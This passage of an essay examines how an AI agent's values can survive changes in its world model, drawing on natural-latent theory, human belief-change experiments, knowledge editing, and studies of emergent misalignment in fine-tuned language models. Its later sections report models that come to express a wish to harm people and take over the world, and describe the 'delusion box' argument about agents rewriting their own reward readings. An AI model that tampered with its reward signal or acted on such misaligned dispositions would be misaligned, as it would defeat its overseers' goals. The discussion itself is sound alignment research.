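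Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice's latent is a mediator and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever model Bob uses, then her latent must be natural. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ can't give any further information about X₂ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

A valued concept doesn't have to be a mediator, though. Knowing that most of the fish are eels doesn't tell us whether the share is 55 or 95 percent, so the two sets of photographs remain correlated. The concept still translates, because it is redundant and the new model contains the mediator. An agent's programmers therefore need to check whether two separate sets of observations would each reveal the thing they care about.

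Many things people care about would fail this check. The caretaker's utility function counts healthy fish, and photographs may not show whether a fish is healthy. The theorem also does not determine whether to count eels that have left for the Atlantic, since they appear in neither set of photographs.

### What two noisy views can share

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but there is a limit to how small those errors can be. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents*, the first in a series of posts from mid-2026, points out that information theorists characterised both conditions about 50 years ago.

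In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner studied the largest variable that two people can each compute with certainty from their own observations, X₁ and X₂. In a diagram that links each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it, a variable that both people can compute must keep the same value along every link. The largest such variable therefore identifies only which connected piece of the diagram contains their observations.

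Noise usually joins all the pieces into one. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip, recorded as one bit, and X₂ is a copy of it. The two people can extract one bit in common. If a random bit replaces the copy 1 percent of the time, every combination of values becomes possible, and the information they can extract with certainty falls to zero. Their mutual information, the average amount that seeing one bit reveals about the other, falls only from 1 to 0.955 bits. With 10 percent replaced, it is still 0.714 bits.

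Two years later, Aaron Wyner asked instead how much information the simplest mediator must contain. If X₂ differs from X₁ 10 percent of the time, they share 0.531 bits, but any variable that makes them independent once its value is known must contain at least 0.873 bits. Gács and Körner's quantity is never larger than the mutual information, and Wyner's is never smaller. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal, which is rare when observations are noisy.

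A simple identity connects the errors. Call the information about Λ that X₂ adds for someone who has already seen X₁ the remainder for X₁, and define the remainder for X₂ in the same way. Write I(A; B) for the mutual information of A and B. For any distribution,

the two remainders together = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

So anything in the concept that one view can't supply alone is either information beyond what the views share or a connection between them that the concept doesn't explain. With the 10 percent noise above, the simplest exact mediator contains 0.873 bits and the views share 0.531, so the remainders total 0.342 bits, or 0.171 for each view.

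The identity implies that if two variables have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) joint distribution with correlation ρ, the simplest exact mediator leaves a remainder of ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for each view.

| Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Simplest exact mediator (bits) | Remainder for each view (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.50 |

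The remainder rises towards half a bit as the views become more alike, but drops to zero if they are identical, because either view can then serve as the concept. Almost perfect agreement is therefore the worst case for finding a concept that explains everything and can be determined from either view alone.

The same half bit appears at the lake if the caretaker's concept is the exact share of eels. Adding the second camera doubles the number of photographs, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds half a bit, however many photographs there were to begin with. The coarser concept of whether most of the fish are eels loses much less. An agent is therefore better off if its values depend on coarse facts rather than exact quantities.

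Allowing a little mediation error makes the remainders much smaller. At a correlation of 0.8, leaving 0.05 bits of the connection unexplained cuts each remainder from 0.42 to 0.26 bits. But for any latent at this correlation, either the mediation error or one of the remainders must be at least 0.16 bits, and this minimum rises to about 0.21 as the correlation approaches 1. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* warns that the real world is not even approximately Gaussian, so these numbers describe a toy case, although the identity holds generally.

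The same post predicts that when two views share many features, a concept common to both will lose features one at a time as the correlations weaken, instead of blurring. Each loss is abrupt but removes little information, because a feature just above the threshold adds almost nothing to the concept. The loss would matter mainly to an agent whose utility function gave that feature a lot of weight.

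### Concepts with and without added noise

The redundancy condition based on remainders is weaker than the one in the theorem about mediators. A latent that consists of the share of eels and the result of an unrelated coin toss has the same remainders as the share alone, even though no photograph shows how the coin landed. Latents that meet the weaker condition are called stochastic. A deterministic natural latent must be nearly a function of each view, which rules out including the coin toss. According to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, deterministic natural latents are approximately unique.

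It was unclear for some time whether a good stochastic latent always implies a good deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) settles the question with a proof that Lorell produced with language models in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that, for any two finite observables, some deterministic latent has a total error at most a constant C times that of the best stochastic one. Lorell's first value for C was 1,771, and contributors have since reduced it to 96. The smallest value that works is at least 1.948.

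If C is 96 and the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, a deterministic latent exists with errors of at most 0.096 bits. If the stochastic errors add up to half a bit, as they easily can with noisy views, the bound is 48 bits, which is useless for most concepts.

A comment on the proof shows that one stronger version of the result is false. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a noisy copy. A stochastic latent can reveal X₁ one time in a hundred and otherwise reveal nothing. It explains slightly more of the connection between X₁ and X₂ than an empty latent does, and gives up very little redundancy. Any deterministic latent that explains as much gives up 100 times more. If we require slightly less explanation, the empty latent is enough and gives up no redundancy.

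A deterministic concept can switch but not drift, because a finite set of observations has only finitely many functions, up to relabelling. It changes by jumping, like a reference with separate candidates, whereas a stochastic concept can drift by degrees. For example, the best deterministic latent for the noisy bit jumps from nothing to the whole of X₁ when the amount of explanation required passes a threshold.

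### Histories that predict the same future

When observations arrive over time, we can also define the smallest concept that predicts by grouping histories into states. Two histories belong to the same state if each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. These states are the coarsest summary of the past that keeps all its information about the future.

Suppose the caretaker records each night whether its trap caught an eel. At first, its model treats each night as an independent flip of a fair coin. Every history then gives the same predictions, so there is only one state, and identifying it takes zero bits. The caretaker then revises the model slightly, so that each night has a 51 percent chance of repeating the previous night's result. The previous result now affects the prediction, so the single state splits into two equally common ones, and identifying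 the current state takes one bit.

The old and new predictions differ by about 0.0003 bits a night, so the caretaker would need about 3,500 nights, or more than nine years, to collect one bit of evidence for the change. Even a repeat probability of 50.01 percent would split the state. A very slight revision can easily split a state, but it can't merge two states whose predictions clearly differ.

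A split like this doesn't have to affect what the agent values. Both new states clearly correspond to the single old state, so both can take its score. The split comes from requiring perfect prediction, so allowing a small error also removes it. If the caretaker keeps treating the nights as independent, only 0.0003 bits of the connection between one night and the next go unexplained, so the empty latent is still natural to within that error.

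### Two models with a million bits between them

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the two models give exactly the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other observations. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) gives a counterexample to the stronger claim that nearly equal predictions imply nearly equal natural latents.

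A channel takes in a message of a million bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. There are two hypotheses about it:

- P₀: the channel works. X₁ is a random message and X₂ is an exact copy.
- Q₀: the channel is broken. X₁ and X₂ are both random and have nothing to do with each other.

One agent is almost sure that the channel works and another is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion:

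P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀
Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀.

The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in each direction. When X₂ matches X₁, P assigns the case almost the same probability as P₀ does, while Q assigns it about 2⁻⁵⁰ times as much, so the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of P to Q is about 50. Matching cases make up nearly all of P's probability, so the average is also about 50. The same calculation works in the other direction, using cases where the messages don't match.

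Under P, the message X₁ is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. It can also be recovered from X₂, except in the rare case where the channel is broken. That case leaves a million bits of uncertainty with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, an error of about 10⁻⁹ bits. Under Q, the empty latent is natural. It is trivially redundant, and it fails to mediate only in the rare case where the channel works, which again gives an error of about 10⁻⁹ bits.

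So each latent is almost perfectly natural for its own model, yet one contains a million bits and the other none. In general, with messages of n bits and a mixing weight of 2⁻ᵐ, the divergence is about m bits, the errors are about n · 2⁻ᵐ, and the latents differ by n bits. If n = 2^(m/2), the errors shrink as m grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially. The divergence grows only linearly, so no bound proportional to it can hold for the difference between the latents.

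An agent that valued the shared message would have nothing to attach its values to after moving from P to Q. Its new latent can take only one value, so even the best translation would give every state the same average score.

Whether moving from P to Q is a small update depends on the measure. Fifty bits is tiny next to a million, but the caretaker's eel trap separated two theories at only 2.3 bits a night. Another common measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. X₁ and X₂ almost certainly match under P and almost certainly don't under Q, so the total variation is about 1 − 2⁻⁴⁹, nearly the maximum of 1.

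Total variation isn't a safe measure either, because even a very unlikely hypothesis can account for a lot of information when a single observation contains a million bits. Suppose the agent is certain that the channel is broken and then gives a probability of one in a thousand to its working. The total variation is only 0.001, but the two ends of the channel now share about 1,000 bits on average, since one time in a thousand they share a million. The empty latent explains none of this. The KL divergence is about 1,000 bits with the new model's predictions first and 0.0014 bits with the old model's first.

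### Keeping both possibilities in the concept

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also offers a partial repair, using a method from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. The method draws a new value for each variable at random, conditional on all the others, and treats the new values together as the latent. With two variables, it draws a new X₁ given the actual X₂, and a new X₂ given the actual X₁. The resulting latent is close to the best natural latent available.

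Under P, the new values nearly always copy the message. Under Q, they are nearly always random noise, but each has a small chance of copying it. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they usually reveal, but the agents now agree more closely about what any particular value would mean. For instance, if both new values are the same string, both agents conclude that this string was the message. On average, their conclusions from a given value differ by only about 100 bits.

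For n variables, this difference is at most n + 1 times the divergence between the two models. The divergence over the original variables is D(P‖Q), and drawing each of the n new values adds at most D(P‖Q) more. With two variables and a divergence of 50 bits, the limit is 150 bits. The bound is weak for a model with thousands of variables. The post calls it mediocre and says a better proof should improve it.

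A comment on the post suggests a simpler solution. People with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a separate set of concepts for each and try to find out which hypothesis is right, rather than forming one concept for the mixture. This works well for the channel, where the concept can be the message if X₁ and X₂ match and the label "no message" if they don't. This concept is natural under both P and Q, with errors of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, far below those of the two latents in the counterexample. An agent that moves from P to Q can keep the concept and just come to believe that there probably isn't a message.

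So the same update can count as a change of concept or a change of belief, depending on which latent the agent uses. This fits Quine's view that the two can't be sharply separated. For an agent with values, the concept that covers both hypotheses is clearly better, because its utility function can score "no message" in advance. But someone has to think of the second hypothesis and supply that score, which the caretaker's programmers never did for eels at sea.

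### When a short message should change a concept

Several readers of the tiny mixtures post doubted that concepts should be stable under small updates. One reader imagined two theories of how to predict activity in the human brain, and a paper reporting an experiment that decides between them. Researchers who read the paper rightly reorganise how they think about the brain. They could have reached the same conclusion from the raw data, the full paper, or just the abstract and the authors' names, which contain very different numbers of bits. The length of a message is therefore a poor guide to how much it should change a reader's concepts.

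This seems right, but the length of a message doesn't determine how strong its evidence is. Suppose the agent with model P receives a note saying that the channel is broken, from a source that would send such a note by mistake one time in a million. However long the note is, it provides only about 20 bits of evidence. The odds that the channel is broken rise from one in a quadrillion to about one in a billion, so the agent should keep its concept of the message. Three such notes from independent sources would raise the odds to about 900 to one in favour of a broken channel. A single transmission in which X₂ failed to match X₁ would be enough to show that the channel is broken, because a working channel never produces one.

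The commenter adds that short but powerful messages may depend on a funnel, a process that has already gathered and compressed a large amount of information about the world. In the brain example, the experimenters did that work. An agent that lets a few bits from such a source change its concepts is relying on whoever controls the source. This is reasonable for a scientist reading a journal, but programmers would worry if one forged abstract could make their agent lose its goal.

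Another reader expects sudden changes at some points, as when water freezes, and mainly wants such points to be rare. No one knows how rare they are in realistic models. The tiny mixtures example requires two hypotheses that are each almost certain in one model and almost impossible in the other, and slightly different training data probably wouldn't produce such models.

The defence of large changes on little evidence also doesn't apply to the two rooms that changed places under de Blanc's method. The brain researchers had a decisive experiment, but sampling error alone could have reversed the values of the agent in de Blanc's case.

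Even a correct change of concept leaves open what the agent should now want. An agent that valued the shared message and learns that the channel is broken has lost its goal, like one that valued caloric. The same commenter proposes counting two models as close if an agent would act much the same with either, instead of comparing their predictions. This would be a more useful measure for programmers, but it can't be the whole answer, because how an agent acts with a model depends on its goal, and the goal is what the programmers are trying to carry over to the new model.

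## Measured effects of small changes in people and language models

Even if a concept can survive an update in theory, it may not in practice. Researchers have tested how far small changes spread by altering one opinion, category, fact or skill, in people or in language models, and measuring what else changed. These experiments can show whether a local change affects judgements about other things, which is what an agent's programmers would worry about. A radical holist could still say that every meaning has changed, even if nobody answers any question differently, and the experiments can't refute that.

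The same change in behaviour can have different causes. If the caretaker stops feeding its eels, it may no longer count them as fish (a change in meaning), it may think they have left for the Atlantic (a change in belief), or it may no longer care about fish (a change in motivation). To find out which, its programmers could ask it to sort photographs, ask it where the eels are, and check how it treats the perch. Most experiments collect only one of these kinds of evidence.

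### Changing one political opinion

People's political opinions are often correlated, so one can guess a person's view on taxes from their view on health care. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse called this static constraint. He distinguished it from dynamic constraint, in which changing one opinion leads a person to change others.

In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) randomly assigned people to read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. All attacked government waste or interference, so a reader convinced by one had some reason to reconsider the other issues. Everyone then answered four questions on each issue. The effects below are in standard deviations.

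| Participants | Effect on the article's own issue | Effect on the other issues |
|---|---|---|
| 3,001 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| 2,524 people from Lucid, a survey firm | 0.245 | −0.02 |
| 2,181 congressional staff, journalists and other "elites" | 0.22 | 0.01 |

*Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* reports an average effect on other issues of −1.7 percent of the direct effect, correcting a published figure of 1.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −8 to 6 percent, so a large spillover is unlikely. Follow-up surveys after 10 and 30 days found no delayed effect.

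The elites' opinions on different issues had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.06 among Mechanical Turk respondents and zero among Lucid respondents. Yet changing the elites' opinion on one issue still didn't change their opinions on the others. Programmers who find that an agent's values are correlated therefore can't conclude that changing one would change the others.

Coppock and Green also tested more closely related questions. Mentioning employers' religious convictions made people about 0.4 points more willing, on a seven-point scale, to let employers refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. It didn't make them more sympathetic to officials with religious objections to issuing marriage licences, or more favourable to school prayer. The only significant effect on the four related questions was a small one in the opposite direction, in a replication with about 2,950 people.

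They then reanalysed and repeated an experiment with a graph of income inequality. Stretching the graph's vertical axis raised by 23 to 26 percentage points the share of people who believed that inequality had increased, but had no significant effect on whether people thought the economic system was fair. A survey answer can't show whether someone has changed a belief about the economy or what they mean by "fair", but the answers about fairness hardly changed, so there is little sign of either. Coppock and Green concede that the people who are easiest to persuade may also have the least connected opinions.

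People did adjust when someone pointed out a contradiction. Some participants wanted smaller government but more spending on education, and half of them received a message noting the inconsistency. Those who received it then gave answers on five other areas of spending that were 0.15 to 0.17 points lower, on a scale from −1 to 1.

*Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* describes an experiment that gave 2,414 people information about either income inequality or social mobility, and told some of them that experts think the two may be linked. The information changed people's beliefs about the topic it covered but had no clear effect on their beliefs about the other topic, even when they were told about the possible link. For that group, the estimated effects on the other topic were in the expected direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

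The experiment tested a model in which checking one's other beliefs takes effort. Let x be the strength of the belief that has changed and y the strength of a related one, both between 0 and 1. The person revises y only if

λ(x − y)² > ck,

where λ is the discomfort of being inconsistent, k is the effort of checking, and c is a number up to 1 that falls when a hint makes the link obvious. Suppose x and y start out equal, λ is 1 and ck is 0.04, so the gap must exceed 0.2. If x rises three times by 0.08, the first two changes leave y alone and the third makes it jump by 0.24. Several contained updates could thus add up to a sudden one, although the hint's failure counts against this model.

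Other experiments did find some spread. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) estimated how about 3,000 people's attitudes were connected, then tried to change their attitude to terrorism or banking. A second experiment of the same size did this with crime or banking. Related attitudes changed too, and those closer to the target in the network typically changed more. In *How we connect our political beliefs*, an interview with Grossmann (2022), Brandt said that these secondary changes were not big, and that in simulations, changing one of a set of connected attitudes often leaves the others unchanged because they hold each other in place. Moderate holists expect meanings to behave this way too.

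### Judgements that shift as clear cases become rare

The political experiments gave people new information or arguments, but people can change how they apply a category without either. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200, blue dots became rarer for some of the students. By the end, these students called dots blue that they would have rejected at the start. The other students' judgements stayed the same.

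The shift occurred even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to be consistent. A similar shift occurred in moral judgements in another study, where 84 students decided which of 240 research proposals to allow. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it cures itching.

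A similar drift in the caretaker's concept of a sick fish could lower its score as the lake improved. Suppose that 20 of its 340 fish are seriously ill and another 30 are sluggish. At first it counts the sluggish fish as healthy, so it counts 320 healthy fish. If it cures all 20 but has started to count sluggish fish as sick, its count falls to 310.

Artificial learners may drift in the opposite direction. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a similar task. When one category became rare, the network missed 39 percent of its members but almost never put other items in it. People also become stricter instead of looser if they learn after each answer whether it was right. Albrecht and Spektor describe later work by Levari in which the human effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category included more extreme examples.

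It is unclear whether the meaning of "blue" changed for the students. They learned nothing new about any particular dot, so this was not an ordinary change of belief. But they may have been comparing each dot with the ones just before it, and Albrecht and Spektor note that any change in the category may not last. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that the mix of colours people see also affects how similar they judge colours to be, even when they aren't asked to name a category. This suggests that the mix affects more than how readily people say "blue".

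Some evidence also suggests that a change in one concept can spread to neighbouring concepts. In *Prevalence Induced Concept Change In Gender Perceptions*, 300 people judged how masculine or feminine faces or objects were. Those who saw only masculine faces or objects later rated neutral behaviours as warmer and less dominant, although this second task didn't ask about masculinity.

### Word meanings learned from text

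Distributional theories tie a word's meaning to the words that occur near it, and a common measure of association between words shows why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them as leading to holism. Let n(w, c) be the number of times that words w and c occur near each other, n(w) and n(c) the number of neighbouring pairs that include each word, and N the total number of pairs. The association between w and c is

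ln[N · n(w, c) / (n(w) · n(c))].

A new sentence about boats changes the association between "eel" and "river" without mentioning either word, because it increases N, the total number of word pairs. If the text contains a million pairs and the sentence adds ten, the association rises by about 0.00001 nats. This makes premise 3 of the holist argument true, but the change is tiny, as Grindrod and colleagues would expect.

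A tiny change can still matter if programmers use similarity scores to make an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose they translate each valued word into the most similar word in the new model. If "eel" has a similarity of 0.7001 to "lamprey" and 0.7000 to "snake", a slight change in either score can switch the translation from "lamprey" to "snake".

### Editing one fact in a language model

Engineers can change a single fact in a language model by adjusting some of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *PropMEND* (2025) lists six kinds of question for checking how far such an edit spreads, four about facts that should change with the edited one and two about facts that should stay the same. *SUIT* (2025) used these questions to compare its own editing method with two others, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on 100 edits about well-known subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers,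 with examples for an edit that changes the eels' breeding place from the lake to the Sargasso Sea.

| What the question tests | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences (whether the lake is a breeding place of eels) | 19 | 21 | 26 |
| Facts about the new answer (which ocean eels breed in) | 26 | 48 | 50 |
| Facts reached from another subject (where the animal in the trap hatched) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
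| The same fact under another name (where *Anguilla anguilla* breeds) | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Other answers that stay correct (if an edit adds a predator of eels, the earlier predators) | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Other facts about the subject (whether eels have gills) | 22 | 60 | 50 |

Even the best method carried an edit to its logical consequences only about a quarter of the time. It also got only half of the other facts about the subject right, although the edit should not have changed them. According to *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), an edit can also affect facts that seem unrelated to it, if the model represents them and the edited fact similarly.

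These percentages are rough. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the benchmark scores only edits that pass an initial check. In that paper's tests, between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits passed, so different methods get scores for different facts. PropMEND found that in 31.9 percent of its test questions, the answer appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could succeed by copying.

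The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on the original version of this benchmark, methods that change weights scored below 50 percent, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Models can therefore draw some consequences from a fact in the prompt that they fail to draw after an edit. An edit is also an unusual way to acquire a belief, so these results may not apply to an agent that learns from evidence.

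For the caretaker, an update that doesn't spread could be as harmful as one that spreads too far. If the caretaker says that eels breed at sea but still plans as if they bred in the mud, it may keep the screen across the outlet and lose its eels, even though its goal hasn't changed. The six kinds of question test only what a model believes, so they don't show whether an edit changes what it values.

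### Narrow training and broad values

The strongest evidence that a small change can spread widely comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

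*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open-weight models. The researchers trained each model on either secure or insecure code, using two random seeds. They then had it complete 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. Comparing secure with insecure code separates the effect of the bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

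Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower after training on insecure code than on secure code, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three others showed the effect with one seed only. Both consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and susceptibility rose with size, so these results give little reason to expect larger models to be unaffected.

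The training was narrow in topic, but with 5,400 examples it may not count as a small update. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task after about 1,000 examples and showed no significant misalignment. Its alignment then fell sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping before that drop, but when they used adversarial prompts, an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. Stopping early may therefore sometimes hide misalignment instead of preventing it.

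The effect of the same training also depends on the model's starting point. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned model versions saved at different stages of pre-training, the long initial training on text. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some versions more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly across stages. The paper conjectures that the internal representations behind this kind of generalisation can suddenly break or recover. If so, test results from one version of an agent may be weak evidence about the next.

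*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that within a single model, activations (the model's internal activity) recorded before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterward. Programmers might therefore be able to find vulnerable values before an update.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a regular relation between how well a model learns a behaviour in one domain and how far the behaviour spreads to another. Let p be how often the behaviour appears in the training domain, q how often it appears in the other domain, and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For each pair of domains, the results lay near a line

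Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p),

and this line was largely the same for different models and training settings. To see what such a line implies, take a = −2 and b = 1. When p is 50 percent, q is only 2 percent. It is 24 percent when p is 90 percent, and 63 percent when p is 99 percent. Most of the spread then comes after the model has nearly mastered the behaviour, which may be why Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear so late.

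The regular line also means that adjusting the training settings generally can't reduce the spread without reducing what the model learns. But when the researchers updated only the last three layers, models could learn the behaviour in its own domain without carrying unsafe behaviour over to others. So how far an update spreads depends partly on which layers it changes, as well as on what the model learns from it.

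### Whether the concept or the motive changed

A model that gives harmful advice after narrow training may have changed its idea of good advice, its beliefs about what is harmful, or its willingness to do harm. Several explanations of emergent misalignment favour the last. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes it to fine-tuning that brings out a persona the model could already represent. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up in one domain, and the traits reappeared in others, such as health and car maintenance. The evil trait carried over less strongly than the other two.

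*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists rival explanations, including one in which the model infers an intention from the training examples and another based on the training process itself, but leaves the question open. It also notes that measured rates of misalignment vary substantially with the judge and the threshold, and don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model that has become worse at answering questions could therefore seem to have changed its values.

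A more direct test compares how a model represents a concept before and after fine-tuning. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Steering, which adds a vector in that direction, makes the model behave more honestly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B and then fine-tuned the model on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

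Steering the fine-tuned model along the old honesty direction raised its honesty score to between 75 and 79 percent, depending on the method, and cut its misaligned answers to between 21 and 24 percent. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. On this reading, the model still had its old concept of honesty but had become less inclined to act on it. That would be a change in motivation, which programmers would not detect by checking whether the agent still understood its goal.

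The result probably rules out a complete replacement of the concept, but not a partial change. If the direction had rotated by an angle θ, a push along the old direction would still have a fraction cos θ of its effect along the new one. That is 87 percent for 30 degrees and 71 percent for 45 degrees, so steering could still work well after a considerable rotation.

A direction that changes behaviour may also differ from the one that best shows whether a concept is present. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models* (2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment, and they differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a model still classifies the same cases as honest. To check that, researchers would need to have the model classify the same examples before and after the update.

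The paper also reports transferring directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The map matches the two models' internal states without using the concept in question. When used to detect a concept, the transferred directions kept 81 to 91 percent of the target model's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 model pairs, they kept less of their effect for steering than for detection. After a change of model, an agent could therefore still recognise what it used to value, while that concept had less influence on its actions.

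## Tying values to observation

The simplest way to protect an agent's values from changes in its world model is to define them through the part of the model closest to experience. Suppose the caretaker has a counter at the lake's outlet that displays a number each evening. Discovering where eels breed can't change what the counter displayed. If the programmers told the agent to keep that number high, rather than to keep fish healthy, its goal would no longer depend on its theory of fish, though it might not be a goal worth giving the agent.

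### The edge of the web of belief

Quine compared our beliefs, from geography to logic, to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. Some experiences would lead us to give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, along with a few related beliefs. Physics and logic lie further in, where no particular experience bears on one statement much more than on another.

Quine's definition suggests that beliefs at the edge are the least secure, because a statement is near the edge if we would probably choose to revise it when a particular experience conflicts with our beliefs. Entrenchment, or how reluctantly we give a belief up, is a separate property. The caretaker's belief that there are three eels in the trap is close to observation, and the caretaker drops it as soon as it sees an empty trap. Its belief that three eels and two eels make five is far from the edge and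 deeply entrenched. Quine thinks even logic can be revised, and mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true.

A utility function can work even if the agent might give up any of its beliefs. It can have one score for a trap with three eels and another for an empty trap, so the agent can change its mind about the trap every night without changing its values. However, the same experiences must still lead the agent to accept "there are three eels in the trap". Entrenched beliefs alone would be a poor basis for values. Arithmetic, for example, holds however many fish die, so a utility function that depended only on arithmetic would give every lake the same score.

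### A utility function over readings

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, a mathematical ideal defined by Marcus Hutter that no computer could run exactly. As Hibbard describes it, the agent takes an action from a finite list at each step and receives a reading from another finite list. A history, h, is the sequence of actions and readings so far, and the utility function u gives each history a number from 0 to 1. Each of AIXI's readings includes a reward, and u(h) is the latest reward. Its world models are computer programs that predict readings from actions. An n-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight.

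Leaving aside how the agent weighs earlier rewards against later ones, the expected score of a plan π is

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · u(h), summed over all histories h.

The world model affects only the probabilities P. An agent that replaces classical physics with quantum physics will expect different readings, but its utility function needs no translation because it already has a score for every history that could occur.

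An update can change a plan's score by at most the total variation distance between the old and new predictions, because u always lies between 0 and 1. If the caretaker decides that eels breed on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge instead of in the Sargasso Sea, but expects the same readings as before, every plan keeps the same score. In the two-room example, de Blanc's translation exchanged utilities of 0 and 1 because two estimates had moved by 0.02. For an agent that valued bright readings, each room's score would have moved by only 0.02. This limit holds however much two models disagree about the observations, whereas natural latents offer a guarantee only when the models agree about them, at least closely.

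The limit still lets the agent change its plans through ordinary learning, which the programmers want. When the caretaker switches from the mud theory to the ocean theory, its probability of seeing young eels come upstream on a spring night rises from 0.01 to 0.5. If it scores 1 for seeing them and 0 otherwise, its expected score for that night rises by 0.49, and it may well take down its screen.

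All this assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and the same list of possible readings. De Blanc described the set of possible reading sequences as one part of an agent's ontology that doesn't change, but this holds only until someone replaces a sensor. Suppose the caretaker has a sensor that reports whether a fish's gills are red or pale, and its programmers install a better one that can also report pink. The utility function has no score for a history that includes "pink", so the programmers need a translation after all.

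A sensor can also change while the readings it can give stay the same. If slime covers the lens, healthy gills may start to register as pale. The utility function is still the same function of the same symbols, but a high score no longer goes with healthy fish.

### Rewriting the readings

De Blanc considered tying values to observation and rejected the idea. The builders of an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. The signal also comes from a system outside the utility function, and the agent may try to manipulate that system.

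Hibbard summarises an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that many agents would do so. They imagine a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its readings before it receives them. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least p, because the agent then gets the full reward of 1 whenever the box exists. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box if

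p > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent with an average reward of 0.8 will use the box if it is at least 83 percent sure that the box exists. If the box does exist, the agent can become that sure by exploring. Ring and Orseau argue that goal-seeking agents and agents that try to predict their next observation would also use the box, but that knowledge-seeking agents would not do so consistently. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

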